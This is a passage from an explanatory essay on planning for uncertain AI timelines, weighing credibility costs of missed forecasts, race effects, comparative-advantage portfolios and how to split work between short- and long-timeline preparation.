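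Trust can also recover. Suppose the damage from a missed date halves every five years. If the date was 2028 and AI arrives in 2033, half of the damage remains when trust matters most. If AI arrives in 2040, less than a fifth remains. Naming a date therefore hurts credibility most if AI arrives slightly later than forecast, before trust has had much time to recover. The test counts such an arrival as part of the long world, but a calculation based on 2040 would understate the damage.

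### When urgency changes the odds

The test treats $p$ as fixed, but an action that speeds up AI also raises the chance of a short world. The publicity campaign in the earlier race example had to improve the odds in the short world by 4 percentage points just to offset that increase.

Anyone who uses the test should use the value of $p$ from before they act. Otherwise, someone who helped raise $p$ from 0.2 to 0.25 would see the limit rise from 0.25 to 0.33, and could conclude that the race they contributed to had made their urgency more reasonable. An urgent campaign can also lower $p$ by slowing AI down. If the long world is safer, that shift is a benefit the simple test leaves out.

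### A portfolio of people

If a community should prepare for both early and late AI, not every member has to do both. Cotton-Barratt suggested a portfolio of separate efforts, some aimed at early AI and others at late AI, rather than a single strategy for both. In Delaney's rough division, policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines and work on US government policy can matter on almost any timeline, while work on policy in China and medium-sized powers matters more if AI arrives later.

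People should specialise by *comparative advantage*, meaning what they do best relative to the alternatives, even if someone else could do it better. Suppose an engineer at an AI company could do 6 units of good by preparing for the short world or 4 by preparing for the long one, while a student could do 1 or 3. The engineer is better at both. If the engineer prepares for the short world and the student for the long one, they do 6 units of good in the short world and 3 in the long one. If they swap, they do 1 in the short world and 4 in the long one. The first arrangement does 5 more units in the short world and 1 fewer in the long one, so it is better whenever the probability of the short world, $p$, is above one in six.

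In a comment on a related question about research that later AI might make unnecessary, Ord offers a rule for how large each share should be. If each doubling of the work on a problem adds the same amount of value, the total work on equally important problems should be proportional to the chance that each will need it. A problem with a 20% chance of needing the work should get a quarter as much as one with an 80% chance.

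One reader of Delaney's post proposed a table with actions as rows, timelines as columns and a rough leverage estimate in each cell. It would show which actions have high leverage on every timeline, and a second table of current effort would show which of those nobody is doing. Even ratings of high, medium and low would help the 100 people in the example above.

A portfolio of work for both short and long timelines works well against the neglect of slow work, because some people keep doing it. It also gives people close to burnout slower work to move to. It does much less to protect credibility, because outsiders hear whoever predicts the most striking date and, if that prediction proves wrong, may also blame people who were preparing for 2040. Nor does it prevent a race, because one reckless company can start one regardless of how everyone else divides their time.

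### Can the harms be separated from the urgency?

Much urgent work can go ahead without the worst of its harms. A campaigner can give a range of years for AI's arrival instead of a single year. A security researcher can help AI companies protect their models without saying that the nation must win a race. A research group can assign four of its five senior people to urgent projects and have the fifth teach, and its director can set working hours that people could sustain for a decade.

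These changes may get the campaigner less press coverage, and they delay the group's urgent projects. But if a precaution reduces $G$ by a tenth and $H$ by half, $H/G$ falls by about 44%, and an action that was well over the limit may fall below it. For most technical work, such precautions have only small drawbacks.

The harm is harder to separate from the benefit when both come from the same action. A company that wants to influence the AI frontier has to be near it, which adds to the competition. Chip export controls hold China back by cutting it off from American chips, which also gives it a reason to make its own. In such cases, people have to estimate $G$ and $H$ as best they can and accept that they may regret the result.

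### The case for giving short worlds priority anyway

People who want most of the field to prepare for a short world argue that urgent work would mostly still be useful in a long one. If that work does more good in the long world than the work it replaced, $H$ is negative and the action passes the test at any $p$.

Ord's rule can support them, because it concerns the total work a problem receives, including work by people who haven't started yet. If 100 people are available now and another 300 would join before a late arrival of AI, then at $p = 0.2$ a fifth of all the work, or 80 people's work out of 400, should go to the short world. Only people working today can do that work, so 80 of today's 100 should prepare for a short world they think is unlikely, leaving 20 for the long one. Even with Ord's own 10% chance, the number would be 40.

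This calculation assumes the 300 will join regardless of what today's workers do. If each person who does long-world work now brings in three others later, and nobody joins otherwise, the best split is reversed: 20 people on the short world and 80 on the long one. These two assumptions match Cotton-Barratt's two models, and he thought the truth was somewhere between them. Since 2015, AI has become well known enough that many of the 300 would probably join without being recruited. They would still need training, and experienced supervisors are already in short supply.
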